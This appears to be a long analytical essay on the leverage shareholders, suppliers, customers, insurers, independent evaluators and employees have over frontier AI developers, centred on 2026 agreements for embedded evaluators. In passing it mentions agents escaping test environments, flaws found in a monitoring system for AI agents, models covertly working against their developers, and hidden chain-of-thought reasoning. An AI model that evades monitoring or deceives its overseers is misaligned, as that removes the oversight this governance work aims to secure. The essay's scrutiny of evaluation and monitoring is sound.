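Shareholders can correctly identify a danger and still lose every vote on it. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

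Some investors can also threaten to sell their shares or refuse to buy any, but many funds can't because they have to hold whatever is in an index. Nasdaq now lets a very large company into its main index after 15 trading days. Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that this forces index funds to buy almost immediately and weakens other investors who want governance changes.

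Lawsuits may be more useful to Anthropic's shareholders than votes. Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect certain corporate records. Since 2025 these have mostly been formal documents such as board minutes and reports to directors, which could include a report to the board's safety and risk committee. The company can usually require the shareholder to keep them confidential.

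Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission and the people its conduct affects. Shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2m worth of it, can sue if the directors fail to do so, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. At the offer price, $2m is about 24,000 shares, which many funds could buy. But the directors are protected if they make an informed and disinterested decision that considers all three interests, and no law requires an independent audit of whether the company serves its mission.

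The founders' control also keeps out investors who want less caution. If Anthropic's shareholders could outvote its founders, they might use that power to speed up a release.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

Suppliers of computing power come closest to being able to shut a developer down. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5bn on computing from SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A developer that lost this much capacity could not replace it in a few weeks. Cloud companies have cut off customers before. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a small social network, within days of the attack on the US Capitol.

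It would be far harder to do that to a frontier developer. If SpaceX suspended its service for a month, it would lose about $3.1bn in revenue and might break its contract. Like the electricity company that can't refuse to sell, a supplier that has promised capacity for years has little discretion until the contract ends, so it should ask for any evidence it wants before signing.

Developers also buy chips from more than one supplier. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so none of the three is indispensable. The hardest supplier to replace is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips the others design. But TSMC sells to the chip designers, not to the developers, so it would have to impose its conditions through the designers.

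Most of these suppliers are also investors. The Korea Times reported that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26bn of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the public offering. Google had already agreed to buy $30bn of Anthropic's notes, a form of loan, and Broadcom had agreed to buy $42bn. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100bn at the offer price. If a dispute over safety evidence reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, each of them would lose more than $10bn, so a threat to cut off supply would hurt the supplier too.

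Even if they had no concern for the wider public, cloud companies would have reason to ask for proof that test environments are sealed, because an agent that escapes from a test may be running in their data centres. But the reported terms of Anthropic's deals cover money, capacity and dates, and none makes delivery depend on a safety test. Some suppliers are also rivals. Google trains Gemini and SpaceX owns the company behind Grok, so Anthropic would be reluctant to show its internal records to either. An independent evaluator could examine the records instead and tell the supplier only whether the developer had passed.

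### Business customers

Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's revenue that year was almost $4.6bn, so the two accounted for about $1.1bn. Under the concession condition, even a 2% chance of losing both would have justified a $20m report, because the expected loss would have been about $22m.

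Large customers can also switch suppliers quickly. In June 2026, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

Many business customers already refuse to buy software that handles their data unless the seller can produce a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how well the company protects customers' information. No general law requires one. The seller pays for a single report and shows it in confidence to every customer that asks, so customers don't have to coordinate their demands. If customers asked AI developers for a similar report on how they contain their test agents, a developer that refused would lose business to a rival that had one.

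So far, customers have mostly wanted to know about things that affect them directly. TheWrap reported that during OpenAI's crisis in 2023, companies that had built entirely on GPT-4 looked for a second supplier in case OpenAI collapsed. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems and complaints about the quality of some models among the reasons Anthropic did badly against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026.

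He doesn't list the summer's security incidents, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was still $16.96bn, 47% more than in the previous quarter. There is no sign that many customers left, although some may have asked hard questions in private, and revenue might have grown faster without the disclosure.

That growth also weakens each customer's bargaining position. The $1.1bn from two customers that mattered so much in 2025 is less than 2% of annualised revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Those customers have probably increased their spending since then, but they would have had to increase it enormously to keep their share of revenue.

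### Insurers

Advocates want someone to check the safety of AI, as insurers once did for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because preventing explosions meant fewer claims. An insurer of AI developers could demand incident logs and inspections, and charge careless companies higher premiums. It would also have a financial reason to verify the developers' answers, which a customer working through a checklist may lack.

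Insurers could learn which boiler designs failed because boilers were numerous and exploded often, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and their models change every few months. In its registration statement, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also has enough cash to pay for ordinary losses itself, so an insurer that asks for too much may lose the customer.

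Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business cover. An insurer can use these clauses without asking for any evidence of safety. The exclusion may lead a customer to ask its AI supplier who will pay if something goes wrong, but the customer could also accept being uninsured for these claims.

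Others offer insurance with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and combines audits against it with insurance. These audits examine products that businesses deploy, so an insurer learns little from them about what happens inside the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

Insurers would have more power over developers if cover were compulsory. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and federal law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its policy covers. A comparable law for AI would prevent developers from ignoring an insurer's questions and give each developer a reason to care how carefully its rivals behaved.

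### Losses that fall on other people

Commercial partners weigh their own losses, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no contract with the developer. Suppose an insurer's policy pays out at most $300m, and an inspection would cut the yearly chance of a $100bn disaster from 2% to 1%. The inspection would save the public an average of $1bn a year, but it would save the insurer only $3m. If it cost $10m, the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

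Shareholders have a similar limit, since they can't lose more than they invested. Securities law is also limited, because it protects people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the registration statement covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. His example is the loss of skills among workers who rely too much on AI, which the document doesn't mention.

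Defenders of commercial pressure can reply that the losses overlap more than this suggests. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company would suffer from a disaster that damaged the wider economy, even if its AI shares did well until then. Courts can also turn harm to others into a cost for investors, as Meta's settlement did. Evidence that a customer requests for its own benefit may also protect others. For example, a report showing that agents can't escape from a test environment is useful to everyone whose systems they might attack.

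The reply works best for frequent, moderate harms that a court can trace to one company. It is weakest for harms spread over so many people that none has a reason to sue, and for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for the damage. Fund managers may also earn their bonuses long before such a disaster occurs.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to everyone else. Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation to report on its mission at least every two years, which gives the company a starting point. But Anthropic would choose what to measure, and people harmed by its products couldn't sue over an omission the way buyers of its shares can. A large customer or lender could demand an independent audit of the statement, but only if it thought harm to strangers was worth bargaining over.

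## The case that independent evaluators can bargain for access

A customer or lender that wanted to know whether a developer contains its test agents properly would need someone qualified to judge. Few people are, because they have to understand how frontier models learn and how agents misbehave, and outsiders have to trust them more than they trust the developer's own staff. Supporters of independent evaluation argue that this scarcity gives evaluators bargaining power. A developer wants to tell customers and regulators that a respected outsider has examined its safety work, and in return the evaluator can ask to see internal systems and publish what it finds. In the concession condition, the evaluator's reputation adds to B, the benefit of agreeing, so the evaluator doesn't need to make threats.

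But the developer chooses the evaluator. OpenAI can't replace an attorney general it dislikes, but it can stop inviting an evaluator or look for a more lenient one. Suppose a strict evaluator's approval is worth $60m to a developer and a bad report costs it $50m. If the developer puts its chance of approval at 70%, inviting the strict evaluator is worth 0.7 × $60m − 0.3 × $50m, or $27m on average. A lenient evaluator who is certain to approve is the better choice if that approval is worth $30m. If customers learn how lenient the evaluator is, and its approval is then worth only $10m, the developer does better with the strict one. Strict evaluators therefore have good reason to publish the terms they work under.

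### Access before the September pledges

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* says METR then seems to have had no special access for a while. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it wanted formal agreements with developers but did not yet have any. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also describes significant limits on outside evaluators' access.

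Developers have since let evaluators see much more. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests in areas from deception to offensive hacking. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to its publications list. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

An unfavourable review did not prevent METR from getting this access. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey with problems of sample size and framing. Three months later, Anthropic let METR study far more sensitive data. Another developer might have reacted differently, since a company that markets itself as cautious may find it awkward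 to drop an evaluator for being critical.

Evaluators can get more access by persisting, as METR and Redwood Research did when OpenAI invited them to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

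Their dependence on OpenAI also affected the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

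### The autumn negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. These are independent assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Amodei said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

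In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. A shared list makes it harder for a developer to play evaluators off against each other, although signatories can still accept worse terms.

In private, both companies wanted more control than their public statements suggested. As late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The fear is reasonable,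 but the second safeguard would also have weakened the evaluators' bargaining position, because an evaluator that can go to a competitor can more easily refuse bad terms.

Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications if they had worked with Anthropic before. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

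The denials and the complaints may both be accurate. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract, a developer can block publication of important evidence by declaring it confidential, without having to approve the full text.

By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. Reuters published its story the following week, so the publicity can't have caused the change, although Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions. On 14 October METR proposed terms under which all developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, NDTV reported. METR's proposal can hardly have persuaded Anthropic overnight, but other evaluators could now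 ask for the same terms.

OpenAI took another month, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. California sued OpenAI that day, but the lawsuit didn't prompt the Transluce agreement, which Transluce had announced on 13 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

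### What the agreements allow

The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The terms for METR come from NDTV, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo's come from its statement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash marks a term missing from these sources.

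| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI must approve each |
| Duration | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended |
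| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | — |
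| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unfavourable findings | METR can publish without approval | Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
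| Describing limits | METR can dispute redactions publicly without revealing what they hide | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and can disclose redactions that affected its conclusions |
| Payment | None; METR uses free access to models | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
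| Disputes | — | — | An OpenAI contact, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, cover different work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for those researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description of the agreement supports that view.

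Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a release. The committee could therefore act on evidence the public never sees. The committee also hears Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. But because the nonprofit's board overlaps so much with the company's, an evaluator may doubt that the committee would take its side against the company.

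Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights, and so far only METR has it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also has an early-stage partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

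A developer can reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before showing it everything. But Anthropic decides which evaluators move up a tier, and it said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. Readers of a first-tier report also can't tell whether Anthropic withheld approval from another report.

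Under a separate OpenAI rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If Apollo can't confirm this from the records open to it, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

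The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumors as fact, and an engineer can be wrong about which system was off. But OpenAI controls both the attestation and most of the records that could replace it. OpenAI's main reason to attest to something embarrassing is that a refusal would probably make readers suspicious.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Other researchers criticised the OpenAI programme as a whole in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have failed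 to ask about.

Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved, even if the employee approaches them. An employee with a serious concern would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI first. The private interviews METR proposed in October would have avoided this.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach until the company dismissed him. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a grievance, but he knows better than most people what the evaluators needed.

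OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and seek statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's claim has some substance. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that evaluators looking for deception needed more than black-box access, in which they send a model questions and read its answers. Six months later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo work with unfinished versions of models and records of their reasoning during training. But Altman had promised access like an employee's. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less, because Anthropic had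 managed something much closer to that a month earlier.

Broad access can leave a small team with too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A team with one narrow question may answer it better. Krell was also unimpressed by Anthropic's comparison with the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, because those inspectors work in bigger teams. Banks also can't remove their inspectors, a protection METR lacks.

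### What embedded evaluators have reported

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher at OpenAI to test the company's system for monitoring agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, and METR and Redwood published the results on 22 October. The pilot began on the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, so the parties had probably arranged it beforehand.

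The pilot review's terms were strict, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't say where it had done so. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect, because both organizations can tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions.

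The agreements that followed the September pledges had produced less by late November. On 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing credited to its six-person team at Anthropic, and Transluce's staff weren't due to start at OpenAI until December.

METR's major report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, came from an earlier project. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators.

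Anthropic let METR publish this estimate two weeks before its stock market listing, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration.

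McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible. But Anthropic would have wanted to protect its commercial secrets even if publishing them were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much it removed for safety.

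The October agreement may give Anthropic less room to remove such evidence. An explanation of why research has sped up doesn't obviously count as customer data, privileged information or a detail of model architecture. If Anthropic removes similar evidence from the embedded team's first report, METR can object publicly, and readers will have a better idea of how narrow these categories are.

### Who pays the evaluators

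An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees risks its income whenever it criticises that developer. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, so losing one developer's goodwill would not bankrupt it. It also doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71m over the previous six months.

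METR would still lose access. It also uses large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could probably buy them with donations, but it could not buy the transcripts of an internal training run.

Critics also question METR's personal connections. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its funders have ties to effective altruism, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Much of the relevant expertise was gained at the developers, so a rule against hiring their former staff would leave few qualified evaluators. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that it can stand up to Anthropic, though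 people with similar backgrounds may still overlook the same problems.

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot. Goodfire is a business, and Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5bn. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may also hope to earn more later, perhaps from OpenAI.

### Researchers without a contract

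Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, researchers can download the model and study it as closely as they like. They can also compare system cards, and investigate an attack from the victim's side if the victim shares its logs. None of this requires a developer to choose the researchers or approve their reports.

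METR's report on Anthropic drew on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

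Researchers can also lose the access they pay for. Developers' terms of service often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, even though some safety tests require it. Around the start of 2024, the image company Midjourney banned the illustrator Reid Southen while he was testing whether its model would reproduce copyrighted film scenes. A banned researcher can sometimes open a new account, but has little hope of forcing the company to restore the old one.

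American law only partly protects independent evaluators. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a model deceives its users. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

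Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Developers would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies for this protection, because a company deciding alone could exclude its critics.

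The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains a version of this promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators respect user data and follow disclosure rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise doesn't cover everyone with an account, and developers have considerable influence over which evaluators qualify.

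Stronger protection for public research would also help evaluators who have contracts. If OpenAI offered Transluce unacceptable terms for the fuller assessment in 2027, Transluce could go back to testing released models and investigating incidents from public evidence. With stronger protection, it could learn and safely publish more that way, so it would lose less by refusing OpenAI's terms.

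## How company staff strengthen or weaken outside demands

A developer's employees usually know about logs that an outside evaluator wouldn't know to request. They may also remember which tests managers rushed and which results alarmed people, and they can contradict the company when its public account is wrong. Senior researchers are expensive to replace, so they can put pressure on the company by withholding their work, as a supplier can by withholding goods.

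Employees can object inside the company, sign a public letter, resign and say why, or report to an authority under a law that protects them. They can also side with management against outsiders, as when OpenAI's staff helped force Sam Altman's return in 2023.

### Objections inside the company

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, drawing on a letter that 20 House Democrats sent Altman in October 2026. The letter cited The New York Times.

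If the account is accurate, the employees had found a serious weakness and could not get it fixed. Greg Casar, the Texas representative who led the letter, had already written to OpenAI once, and the company's reply of 31 August didn't mention the warnings. An internal objection helps outsiders only if they hear of it, and asking the company a general question may not reveal it.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

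In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing and believed he had given up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause, though Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees it would not enforce the terms.

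OpenAI gave in quickly, probably because the terms embarrassed it in front of people it wanted to hire and it lost little by dropping them. Former employees became potential witnesses for outsiders, although they still could not disclose confidential information.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wanted companies to provide an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They also argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct,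 while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

### Letters across rival companies

In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Anthropic had held to those limits, but Google and OpenAI both later agreed to allow "any lawful use" of their AI in the Pentagon's classified work, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*.

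"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, attracted far more support. It asked the US government to work with other countries to build the technical means and institutions for slowing the automation of AI research if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not ask any company to slow down now. It also did not ask for safety evidence. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

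*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the open letter's signatory list, saved on the first day, with 1,134 names or anonymous entries: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) relays a slightly later count, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz observes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

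OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. They gave up little by doing so, since a company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone would benefit from a way to make its rivals slow down too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft but thought the cautious wording had won it more signatures.

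At least one member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, supported the letter and used it to call for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Outsiders also learned from it that hundreds of people who build these models fear losing control of them, though it did not address the safety of any particular model. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, even though senior people at their own companies had signed. Some may have had reasons other than fear, but presumably more of them would be afraid to sign a letter that criticised their employer.

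### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned publicly in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), many colleagues had been saying the same in private, and one of them wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down if its rivals did too. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic.

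METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken Coxon, so evidence that outsiders obtained from one developer helped cause a resignation at another. The resignation then added to the pressure for more outside access, though it is hard to say how much, because Amodei had already signed the July letter and the breach had alarmed politicians. A researcher who resigned with the same message in a quieter month might have attracted little notice.

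### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The three had campaigned to keep models' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies not to adopt designs that hide more of this reasoning. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he shared it with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting permission to talk to him. Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, because METR had contracted Greenblatt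 to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face breach.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

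Neither side disputes these events, or that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, but they disagree about why the company fired the three researchers. OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing them for raising concerns in the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

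All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

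OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

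OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't show that its reason is false. Employers often keep such matters private, and a full explanation might reveal the secret OpenAI was trying to protect. Both accounts could also be partly true, if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had become a nuisance. It would help to know how the company treated other employees who discussed work on Signal.

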